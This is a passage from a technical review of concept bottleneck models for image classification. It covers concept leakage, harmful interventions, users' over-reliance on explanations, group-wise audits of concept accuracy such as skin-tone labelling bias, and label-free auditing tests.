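| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, and the concepts helped them predict the model's output barely better than example photos did. When asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The label-free CBM has 25 to 35 weights per class, which is near the upper end of that range, while the "frying" prediction has 332 contributions, which is far above it.

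Ramaswamy and colleagues also found problems that a reader can't detect by looking at the photo. They explained one scene classifier twice, fitting the concepts on a different set of labelled photos each time. With the first set, ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With the second, Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". When they used the two sets to label 123 units of the network, 60 units got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The sets differ in content (dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photos and 0.5% of ADE20k's), which probably explains much of the disagreement. A user normally sees only one of the two explanations and has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

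Some plausible explanations may also use concepts that are too hard for the model to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's features. They compared average precision for concepts and classes, adjusting for how common each one is. Average precision is high when photos that show the concept or class rank above those that don't. The median adjusted score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for classes.

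One explanation of "bathroom" listed a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. Few users would question "toilet" as a reason for "bathroom". But all five concepts were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, which scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for the toilet and 9.6% for the screen door. If a network recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms mainly by their toilets. This doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because a weak signal for "toilet" could still contribute something.

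### When a correct correction makes things worse

A user who spots an error can intervene by correcting the concept score, which updates the prediction. The correction should help if the score measures only the concept it is named after, but it can make the prediction worse if the score also carries other information about the label (leakage).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CBM has to tell crows from cormorants. Both have black wings, but the extractor has learned to give crows a score of about 0.4 for "black wings" and cormorants about 1.0. The classifier takes advantage of this and computes

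total for crow − total for cormorant = 3.5 − 5 · (score for "black wings")

A user sees a photo of a crow, notices that the score is too low, and sets it to 1.

| | Score for "black wings" | Crow minus cormorant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 1.5 | crow |
| After | 1.0 | −1.5 | cormorant |

The user was right about the wings, but the classifier was also using the value 0.4 to identify the species, and the correction erased that information. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also say in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* that such failures happen because a human edit puts only the intended information into the concept.

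Even without leakage, a correction can do harm if it fixes only one of two errors that cancel out. Suppose the CBM predicts "crow" whenever 3 · (black wings) + 3 · (in a tree) − 2 is positive. For a crow on a beach, the true values are 1 and 0, which gives +1. If the extractor gets both concepts wrong, the values are 0 and 1, and the result is still +1. If a user then corrects only the tree, the result drops to −2 and the CBM no longer predicts "crow". Correcting the wings as well restores the right answer.

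*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average prediction loss after the corrections minus the average loss before. The paper studies hybrid concept bottleneck models, in which some information reaches the classifier without passing through the concept scores. A correction changes the scores but not this other information, so the classifier may receive a combination that did not occur in training.

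They trained such models on the bird dataset with human labels for 50 concepts, using a method meant to make interventions safe. The method rewards the model for predicting well once all the concepts are correct, and the model did so. But when they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections in 91.2% of the orders. The harm was small, averaging 0.0054 at the worst point, compared with 0.0198 from correcting every concept in a model without this training. Adding a penalty for harmful single corrections reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the harm at the worst point to 0.0004. All versions classified about 78% of the birds correctly, so the harm could not be detected from class accuracy.

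Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that leakage is to blame. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), he points out that several models designed to leak respond to interventions at least as well as other models. He proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless: the extra path holds everything about the class that the concepts miss, and each concept's contribution stays in its own score. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. Leaky models can therefore respond well to corrections, but each one needs testing, including with only a few of its concepts corrected.

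In most tests of intervention, a program inserts the true concept values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people change the values instead. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a CBM, and 104 other participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with one. Interventions often made the concepts more accurate, but the models' predictions mostly didn't improve. The exception was a deliberately weakened blackjack model, whose predictions stayed the same or got better.

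The dermatology study also showed signs of over-reliance. Doctors who made no interventions agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was correct on only 70% of the images. Doctors who did intervene agreed with its initial prediction 65.6% of the time. The study included so few doctors that these results are only suggestive.

### Why familiar words can mislead

Named concepts make some errors easier to see. In the strainer photo that a CBM labelled "poke bonnet", the concept "a hat" shows what went wrong, whereas a heatmap would have highlighted the strainer and looked reasonable. Clinicians also seem to value named concepts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes ten radiologists who rated heatmaps for prostate scans poorly, while seven who used interactive concepts for the same task reported better understanding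 and trust. Both samples are tiny, and neither result shows that clinicians notice when an explanation is wrong.

Familiar words can also lead users to trust a score more than they should. A user who checks "black wings" against photos of crows will approve it nearly every time, even if the unit behind it really recognises crows. Debole and colleagues give an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which nobody could discover by checking whether the person looks young.

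Experiments with other kinds of explanation suggest that people often accept bad ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the types of support they liked and trusted least.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested 136 people who identified birds with explanations that were sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people classify architectural styles with written explanations. Wrong explanations hurt participants' performance even when the AI's advice was correct, and participants did worse afterwards without the AI. Users who learn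 from a wrong explanation may therefore keep making the mistake after they stop using the system. Both experiments used deliberately wrong explanations, so they don't show how people respond to the subtler errors of a real concept extractor.

Missing reasons may be the hardest errors for users to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on written chains of reasoning with planted errors. When the final answer was wrong, 35% of participants missed an omission and still reported high trust or agreement, compared with 14% for a contradiction and 12% for an invented fact. If concept lists work the same way, users are more likely to object to a wrong concept, such as "a hat", than to notice that a relevant one, such as "straw mat", is missing.

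None of these experiments were designed to test people from the groups that explanations tend to misdescribe. Bogani and colleagues recruited only native English speakers from the UK, and the tasks involved birds, emails, buildings, card games and skin conditions rather than people's homes, clothes or jobs. A surgeon who saw "a nurse" in the explanation of her own photo would probably object at once, but a user who shares the stereotype might not notice the error.

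## How can an auditor measure the distortion with some labelled images?

Users miss many wrong concepts, so someone should check the concepts before users see them. The most direct way is to have people label some images for those concepts and compare their labels with the model's scores. Debole and colleagues did this for VLM-labelled CBMs. Their study is a good template for an audit, although it reports only averages over all images.

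They used three datasets with human concept labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts such as "red wall", and the model predicts whether a picture shows a red pill. CelebA has 39 concepts such as "wearing necktie", and the model uses them to predict a celebrity's gender. The third is the bird dataset described earlier.

They trained five models on each dataset: LaBo, a label-free CBM, VLG-CBM, a CBM trained on the human labels, and a CBM trained on the answers of the chat model LLaVA. All five used the vocabulary of the human labels, because a concept invented by a language model would have no human label to compare it with. This kind of audit therefore can't find gaps in a vocabulary.

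### Do the pretrained models agree with people?

Debole and colleagues first compared the pretrained models' labels with human labels. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives it finds. The table gives precision first, then recall.

| Source of the labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
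| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which give "present" and "absent" equal weight, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no concept. CLIP is only slightly better than chance on the birds. The Shapes3d figures aren't directly comparable, because there CLIP had to pick one concept from each group, such as one of ten wall colours.

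CLIP's cosine similarities have no natural cutoff between yes and no, so Debole and colleagues used some of the human labels to fit one for each concept. A VLM-labelled CBM used in practice has no such labels, so its yes-or-no answers could be worse.

Class information may also have helped Grounding DINO get its apparently excellent result on the birds. Debole and colleagues may have followed Srivastava and colleagues in having the detector search each photo only for concepts listed for that photo's class. If they did, and based the lists on the human labels, the detector could rarely report a concept that the species lacks. They also named the image's class in LLaVA's prompt before asking about a concept. A model that has learned what a typical crow looks like can then answer "yes" to "black wing" without using the photo. An auditor should therefore hide the class from whoever labels the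 concepts, whether a person or a model.

Results also depend on the measure. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a concept accuracy of only 24% for CLIP on the same bird dataset, so it is safest to compare extractors within a single study.

### Four measures of a trained model

Good labels don't guarantee good concepts, so Debole and colleagues also measured the concept scores of the trained CBMs in four ways.

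The first measure is concept AUC, which averages the AUROC from the CHILI test over all concepts. It needs no cutoff, and it isn't inflated when a concept is rare.

The second is leakage. The auditor sorts the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, the auditor trains one simple classifier on the model's scores for the first ℓ concepts and another on the human labels for the same concepts. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures how well each predicts the class:

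gap(ℓ) = F1 with the model's scores − F1 with the human labels

leakage = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (1 − average F1 with the human labels)

Suppose there are three concepts. Predicting the class from the human labels gives an F1 of 0.5 with one concept, 0.6 with two and 0.9 with all three. Predicting it from the model's scores gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.133. The F1 values from the human labels average 0.667, and dividing 0.133 by 1 − 0.667 gives a leakage of 0.4. The model's scores for the first concept predict the class better than the human labels for that concept do, so the scores must contain other information about the class.

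This measure can miss leakage in a model that classifies badly, because such a model can hardly beat the human labels. LaBo's leakage score on the birds was 0.01, but its F1 for the species was only 0.27.

The third measure, disentanglement, tests whether each score depends on one concept or several. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, predicts the human labels from the model's scores. Let P(i,j) be the share of score i's total relevance that goes to predicting concept j. Then

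D(i) = 1 + Σ P(i,j) · log P(i,j)

where the sum runs over all k concepts and the logarithm has base k. If the score for "bangs" is relevant only to bangs, D is 1. If there are four concepts and the score is equally relevant to bangs and hair colour but to nothing else, D is 0.5. A score for "bangs" that was relevant only to hats would also get 1, so disentanglement can't replace a test of accuracy.

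The fourth is impurity. Some concepts tend to occur together, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, and a good model should reflect this. The auditor builds two relevance tables, one for predicting the human labels from the model's scores (R) and one for predicting them from the human labels (R\*). Impurity grows with the sum of (R(i,j) − R\*(i,j))² over all pairs, so it rises when the model's links between concepts are stronger or weaker than those in the human labels.

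Most of these measures overlap. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. An auditor with little time could reasonably start with concept AUC and add leakage, which wasn't correlated with disentanglement or impurity.

### Accurate about gender, wrong about neckties

The clearest result comes from CelebA.

| Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
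|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

All five models predict gender almost perfectly, but the concept predictions are much worse in the four that learned from pretrained models. If an explanation from one of these four lists "wearing necktie" as a reason for "male", the gender prediction is probably right, but the person may not be wearing a necktie.

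LLaVA's prompt may partly explain the leakage of 0.99. In CelebA the class is the person's gender, so the prompt revealed the gender before asking about a moustache, and gender could then influence every answer. The prompt can't be the only cause of leakage, though, since VLG-CBM leaks almost as much without such a prompt.

If the concept AUC of 0.38 is an ordinary AUC, it is worse than chance, and CelebA photos with a necktie typically score lower for "necktie" than photos without one. The paper's appendix doesn't mention any rescaling that would explain such low values. But Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, tested the same kinds of models on the same datasets and got much higher values for what they call ROC AUC. The table gives the original study's number first and the later study's second.

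| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.31 / 0.72 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.31 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.32 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.91 |
| Share of concepts present | 14% | 22% | 20% |

The models' disentanglement scores are nearly the same in both studies, so the models hardly changed and the measure must have. The original values look more like areas under a precision-recall curve than results of the common rescaling 2 · AUC − 1, which would turn LaBo's 0.66 on CelebA into 0.32 rather than 0.38. With a precision-recall curve, random scores get an area roughly equal to the share of photos that show the concept, so 0.38 would be better than the 0.22 expected from chance.

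On CelebA, the CBM with human labels ranks about 93% of pairs correctly, while the three VLM-labelled models in the later study rank 62% to 68% correctly. These three do much worse than the human-labelled model but better than chance. Only the label-free CBM on birds falls below chance.

### Splitting the errors by group

Average recall can hide poor recall for one group. In a set where 90% of the photos show group A and 10% show group B, a concept might be equally common in both groups. If the extractor finds it in 90% of the A photos that contain it but only 75% of the B photos that do, overall recall is 88.5%, which is high enough that the problem with B is easy to miss.

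The remedy is to compute two rates for each concept and group:

recall = photos in which the extractor finds the concept and people do too / all photos in which people find it

false alarm rate = photos in which only the extractor finds the concept / all photos in which people don't find it

The groups can be genders, skin tones, regions or income levels. Low recall matters most for concepts that look different from place to place, such as stoves. False alarms matter most for stereotypes, as when an extractor reports "a nurse" for female surgeons more often than for male ones. Bias amplification is calculated from the predicted classes, so it may not reflect this error if the class is still right.

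Both rates should use the audited system's cutoff, which should be the same for every group. Computing a separate concept AUC for each group isn't enough. Suppose that in rich homes, photos with a stove score 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for "stove", and photos without one all score below −0.4. In poor homes, every score is 1.15 lower, like the shift estimated earlier from Dollar Street. The AUC is 1 in both groups, because photos with a stove still score higher than photos without one from the same group. But with a cutoff of zero, the extractor finds all four stoves in the rich homes and only two in the poor ones.

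The photos should also be similar across groups. If one group's photos are darker or show more distant objects, the gap may come from the photography. It would still disadvantage people whose photos look like that, but it would need a different fix.

### How many labelled images are enough?

Suppose an extractor's recall for a concept is 0.90 in one group and 0.75 in the other. The gap is 0.15, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

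0.15 ± 1.96 · √[0.90 · 0.10 / n + 0.75 · 0.25 / n]

where n is the number of photos in each group that show the concept.

| Photos with the concept, per group | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 30 | −0.04 to 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| 800 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

With 30 photos per group, the interval includes zero, so the auditor can't rule out that the observed gap is due to chance. But the true gap could be as large as 0.34, so the result doesn't show that the extractor's recall is the same for both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap the size of the observed one, the auditor needs about 100 photos per group. If the recalls were 0.90 and 0.85, the auditor would need nearly 700 per group.

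Only photos that show the concept count toward recall. If a concept appears in 5% of photos, collecting 200 examples from a random sample means labelling about 4,000 photos per group. Searching for likely examples with CLIP would require less labelling, but it would leave out photos in which CLIP misses the concept, so the measured recall would be too high. Captions or object labels written by people, if they exist, are a safer way to search.

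Three other problems can make a result look more certain than it is:

- Testing all 112 bird concepts at the 95% level would produce five or six significant gaps on average even if there were no real ones. The auditor should choose a few concepts in advance or apply a stricter threshold.
- The formula assumes that the photos are independent. Dollar Street's Canadian photos, all from one home, contain much less information about Canada than the same number of photos from different homes would.
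- Combining groups soon uses up the data. Dividing 200 photos by two genders, three age groups and three skin tones leaves about 11 for each combination.

### Where to find group labels

The auditor needs images with two kinds of labels, one for the concepts and one for the groups. Few datasets have both.

One of the most detailed sets of labelled images is *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), which contains 32,000 photos of 50,000 people. Annotators assigned each person to one of 52 categories, most of them jobs and hobbies, such as "guitarist" or "teacher". They also labelled perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. Further labels for hair, hats, headscarves, glasses, face masks and tattoos can serve as concept labels, so an auditor could test, for example, whether an extractor recognises a headscarf equally well on people with light and dark skin.

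| Dataset | Group labels | Who or what determines the group | Possible concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Gender presentation, age, skin tone | Trained annotators looking at the photo | Hair, clothing accessories, tattoos, jobs |
| Dollar Street | Country, income | The household's location and income | Household objects |
| GeoDE | World region | Where the photo comes from | Everyday objects |
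| SkinCon | Skin type | Annotators looking at the photo | 48 clinical signs |

The group labels in FACET describe how people look to others, not how they identify. Gustafson and colleagues say that nobody can determine a person's gender from a photo, and they chose not to label race, which they don't consider visually salient. Lighting and the annotator's own skin tone affect judgements of skin tone, so three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring shades on a ten-shade scale, and FACET reports how often they chose each shade. The annotators came from North and Latin America, the Middle East, Africa, and East and Southeast Asia; none are listed from Europe or South Asia.

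Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller. If two equally large groups have recalls of 0.90 and 0.75, and annotators assign a random 20% of each group to the other, the measured recalls become 0.87 and 0.78. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the group labels are uncertain.

The concept labels can have similar problems. Gustafson and colleagues allowed a second category for ambiguous cases, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. If annotators tend to put "nurse" first for women, an audit that uses only the first category will mark the extractor as correct when it repeats that stereotype. CelebA is worse in this respect because it includes labels such as "attractive", which no auditor can verify.

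FACET is also less suitable for auditing SAM than for auditing CLIP, because its photos come from SAM's training data. FACET includes 69,000 outlines labelled as person, hair or clothing, but SAM produced them, so they can't serve as an independent standard for judging SAM.

To find candidate photos, Gustafson and colleagues searched captions and tags for words related to the 52 categories. They avoided image classifiers because classifiers can be biased, but captions can be skewed too. If a caption mentions a woman on stage without mentioning her guitar, the search for guitarists may miss her.

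### When the human labels have the same bias

In medicine, an audit by group seems especially important because some signs look different on dark skin. But no published medical study appears to report the concept accuracy of a VLM-labelled CBM separately by skin tone or sex. On the skin lesion dataset in *Concepts Worth Having*, three VLM-labelled models had a concept AUC of only 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.91 for a CBM with human labels, but Debole and colleagues report only the average. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) finds that a chat model for skin diseases performs worse on darker skin, but it tests the model's diagnoses rather than its concepts.

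*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It audited both SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photos of skin diseases that experts labelled for clinical signs, and a concept model trained on those labels. Removing near-duplicates left 2,217 photos, only 242 of them of dark skin.

Some diseases may be more common in photos of one skin tone, so they compared photos of the same disease:

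log-odds that the label says "present" = α(disease) + β · (1 for dark skin, 0 for light skin)

The number e^β is the odds ratio. A value of 1 means that experts marked the sign equally often on both skin tones. For erythema (redness of the skin), it was 0.17. At that ratio, if experts marked erythema in half of the light-skin photos of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin photos.

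| Sign | Odds ratio in the expert labels | Odds ratio in the model's yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Erythema | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hyperpigmentation (darkened skin) | 6.19 | 8.94 |
| Hypopigmentation (lightened skin) | 4.50 | 4.37 |

The model reproduced the pattern on photos it hadn't seen in training, although it never received the skin type as an input. The labels for papules and scales, two signs that don't depend on colour, didn't clearly differ between skin tones.

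Erythema looks less red on dark skin, so the experts may have missed it. Changes in pigmentation stand out more on dark skin and are more common there after inflammation, so at least part of the difference in pigmentation may be real. The odds ratios alone can't show which labels are wrong.

This is a serious problem for an audit by group, because the audit treats the human labels as the truth. Suppose 100 photos of dark skin show erythema, the experts marked it in 40 of them, and the model finds it in the same 40. The audit would report a recall of 100%, although the true figure is 40%. If a better model found erythema in 80 of the photos, including those 40, the audit would count the other 40 correct detections as false alarms.

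Software that looks for labelling errors did not reliably detect missing labels in a test by Li and colleagues. They ran three such methods on photos without an erythema label, using captions that dermatologists had checked to identify possible omissions. The methods' AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.65, while a simple baseline that used only how often experts marked erythema for each disease reached 0.72. All three methods rely on a model trained on the suspect labels, and such a model may reproduce their errors.

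One of the methods could make the labels worse. It flagged existing erythema labels as suspicious about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged missing labels only about half as often. An auditor who acted on these flags might remove even more erythema labels from photos of dark skin.

A second set of labels helps only if the second group of experts can see what the first missed. The dermatologists who checked the captions had only the same photos, and a comparison of their captions by skin tone was inconclusive because it covered just 109 images. Li and colleagues recommend telling annotators what each sign looks like on dark skin, where erythema often appears violet or dusky rather than red. Where possible, labels from in-person examinations would be a better standard than any label based on the photo.

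## What can an auditor test without concept labels?

Deployed systems rarely come with concept labels. Without them, an auditor can still use the six tests below to expose a faulty explanation. The tests can't prove that a concept's name fits the image, because that requires human judgement or a substitute for it.

### Replace the vocabulary with random words

An auditor can test whether the concept names matter to the classifier by replacing the vocabulary with the same number of random words, retraining the concept and class layers with the same settings, and comparing class accuracy. This requires the training photos and their class labels. If accuracy barely changes, as happened with the linear CBMs described earlier, the original accuracy is not evidence that the concepts mean anything.

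The random concept layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues used as a control takes less computation. The auditor freezes a layer of random numbers with as many outputs as the real vocabulary has concepts and trains only the class layer, so the auditor can work from stored image features.

Correct concepts can still produce a bad result. On the coloured shapes, a concept layer trained on correct labels made essentially no errors, yet the class layer still used leaked information. A good result is also weak evidence that the concepts are correct, because a unit called "boat" that really detects water may help the classifier more than a random word would.

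Some models also use information that bypasses the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues check for this by training a linear classifier on the scores alone and comparing its accuracy with the model's. The check needs only concept scores and class labels. They applied it to a concept embedding model, which shows users one score per concept but passes a longer vector for each concept to the class layer. With species-wide labels, the model classified 76.9% of the birds correctly and the linear classifier 69.7%. With photo-by-photo labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Users of this model therefore can't see some of the information behind its predictions.

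### Compare the concept photos with the photos in use

Post-hoc CBMs can learn their concepts from example photos that look unlike the photos the system later receives. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure this mismatch with a domain discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the two sets apart:

1. Take about as many photos from each set and compute their features with the audited system's image network.
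2. Train a linear classifier on some of them to predict which set a photo came from.
3. Measure its error rate e on the remaining photos and compute the divergence, d ≈ 2(1 − 2e).

If the classifier can only guess, e is 0.50 and d is 0. If it is wrong about one photo in ten, d is 1.6. The divergence matters because of a result from learning theory:

concept error in use ≤ concept error on the example photos + d/2 + sampling term + λ

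Here λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both sets. When d is 0.4, the bound allows the concept error to rise by 20 percentage points, plus the last two terms. When d is 1.6, it allows a rise of 80 points plus those terms, which rules out almost nothing. The divergence is therefore better for ranking sets of example photos than for predicting how many errors a system will make.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared four sets of images of coloured shapes with one another and found that the divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error between sets. When they paired the bird dataset with Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels, the correlation was above 0.85. But two datasets allow only four pairings, two of which match a dataset with itself, so the evidence from real photos is limited.

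The method assumes that a concept means the same thing in both sets and that one rule could recognise it in both, which makes λ negligible. This assumption fails if the people who labelled the example photos wouldn't have called a ring of stones around a fire a "stove". The discriminator may also pick up harmless differences, such as a change of camera. If CLIP labelled the concepts on photos just like those in use, d will be close to 0 however many labels are wrong.

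The same test works for label-free CBMs, with the photos used to train the concept layer as the first set. An auditor who knows where the photos in use come from can run the test once per region. If the divergence is much higher for one region, the auditor has a reason to check the concepts there first.

### Change one thing in the picture

An auditor who can submit photos and read the concept scores can alter one thing in a photo and see which scores change. If the "black wings" score depends on the wings, covering them should lower it.

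In several models, a concept's score hardly falls when the image region showing that concept is covered. Saralajew and colleagues report that label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score when Jeon and colleagues blacked out its region. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because Jeon and colleagues first converted each score to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. A score that fell from 1 to 0 would still appear to keep 68% of its value. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that, for label-free CBMs on the bird data, covering the relevant region had almost the same effect as covering an irrelevant one.

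That comparison with an irrelevant region is essential, since any damage to a photo can change the scores. Yan and colleagues choose their control regions carefully when they train their CBM. They use other parts of the same object that are closest in size to the target, or copies of the target's outline shifted elsewhere on the object. An auditor can borrow this design and compute

specific effect = drop when the target is covered − average drop when a control is covered

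Saralajew and colleagues ran such a test on the concept embedding model. Blurring the body part a concept describes lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The explanation stayed nearly the same while the prediction changed, so it could mislead people who rely on it.

Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests in general, arguing that no way of removing a concept is neutral and that the altered image may be so unlike any real photo that the model's response to it means little. Matched controls reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because a covered wing and a covered patch of belly may look unnatural in different ways.

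#### Backgrounds

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi group an image's patches by the similarity of their CLIP features. They then block one group at a time from passing information to CLIP's summary vector, rather than painting over its pixels. The resulting drop in cosine similarity between image and text measures how much that group contributed. They also locate the object with Grounding DINO and SAM, and count an error as background-driven if the important regions overlap mainly with the background.

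On ImageNet, 9.1% of a standard CLIP model's errors were driven by the background, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape. COVAR tests the effect of backgrounds more directly. It starts with 50 photos from each of 33 classes. An image editor placed each object in 20 new settings, and further edits changed its size, angle or position, bringing the total to 396,000 images.

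The new backgrounds lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points, and by more than 50 for some classes. The share of errors caused by the background rose to 15.6%, and to 33.9% when the object's size also changed.

These shares probably understate how much backgrounds matter. They leave out correct predictions made for the wrong reason, such as a water ouzel, a river bird, that CLIP recognised by the water around it. They also leave out any cases where a new background confuses the model while the heatmap stays on the object. However, the editor may have damaged some objects, which would exaggerate the fall in accuracy. The study measured class predictions rather than concept scores, but an auditor can run the same procedure with a concept such as "black wings" as the text.

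#### Apparent gender and image quality

Edits can also test for stereotypes, much as CAFE's edited photos tested SAM 3. The auditor changes a person's apparent gender, keeps the clothes and the room, and compares the score for "nurse" before and after. Suppose that in 50 photos the cosine is on average 0.014 higher when the person looks like a woman, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% interval is then

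0.014 ± 1.96 · 0.03/√50 = 0.014 ± 0.008

so chance is an unlikely explanation. These numbers are invented, but they show why comparing each photo with its own edited version takes relatively few photos. The auditor should also make control edits that leave gender alone, since the editor itself may shift the scores. And someone should check that it didn't add make-up or turn scrubs into a blouse.

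A simpler edit is to degrade some photos slightly, after which an auditor can compare the ranking of concepts before and after. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports that corrupting the images almost completely reordered the concept scores in all three CBMs tested, although the direction of CLIP's image vector changed little. A small shift can reorder the scores because CLIP's cosines lie close together. The models still produced explanations, with no warning to the user. The evidence comes from one version of CLIP and two datasets, and it is not yet known whether ranking changes can flag such failures in practice.

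### Compare two extractors

An auditor can run a second extractor on the same photos with the same vocabulary and compare its results with those of the first. Cosine similarities from different models aren't on the same scale, so it is better to compare how the models rank the photos. For each concept, the auditor can look at the photos that one model ranks in its top 10% and the other doesn't.

Disagreement between two concept extractors sets a minimum for their combined error rate. If they give different yes-or-no answers on 30% of photos, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Agreement is much harder to interpret. Two extractors that are each wrong on 20% of photos will disagree on 32% if their errors are independent, but if they make exactly the same errors, they will never disagree, and comparing them won't reveal any of the errors.

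Shared errors are a risk because most of these models learned from web captions, often filtered by an earlier CLIP model. Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 models, including four of the same size and image resolution that learned from different datasets. The table gives the share of each model's errors driven by the background.

| Training data | New background | New background and size |
|---|---|---|
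| OpenAI's original data | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| LAION-2B | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| DFN-2B | 15.7% | 29.6% |

The shares are similar, but the models may not fail on the same photos. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected data such as DataComp reduces reliance on the background. Their results support this only weakly, because a smaller DataComp model had the highest share of all 18 models when the size changed, at 50.7%. That model divides images into coarser patches, and a DataComp model with patches half as wide had a share of 30.5%, so patch size may matter more than the data.

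The second extractor should therefore differ from the first in as many ways as possible. A model trained on captions in many languages, or a detector trained on bounding boxes, is a better choice than another CLIP model trained on English web data.

### Search the training photos for tied concepts

The auditor may not know which backgrounds or objects to edit. *ConceptScope* presents a tool that searches a set of class-labeled photos for candidates, without access to the audited model.

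The tool first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features for ImageNet. Each unit of the autoencoder serves as a concept, and GPT-4o describes it from the images that activate it most. For every class, the tool then separates concepts that help define the class from those that merely accompany it. Let s be CLIP's cosine between an image and the class name. The tool computes two ratios, averaged over the photos of the class:

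N = s(whole photo) / s(photo with the concept covered)

S = s(photo with everything else covered) / s(whole photo)

N is high if the concept is necessary for recognising the class, and S is high if it is sufficient. In this invented example, the class is "sea turtle" and the cosine for the whole photo is 0.30.

| Concept | Cosine with the concept covered | Cosine with only the concept visible | N | S | Average |
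|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shell | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| sand | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Concepts whose average is well above the usual value for the class, such as the shell, count as part of the class, and the rest count as context. The tool reports a context concept as a bias if its activation in photos of the class is more than one standard deviation above the average for context concepts.

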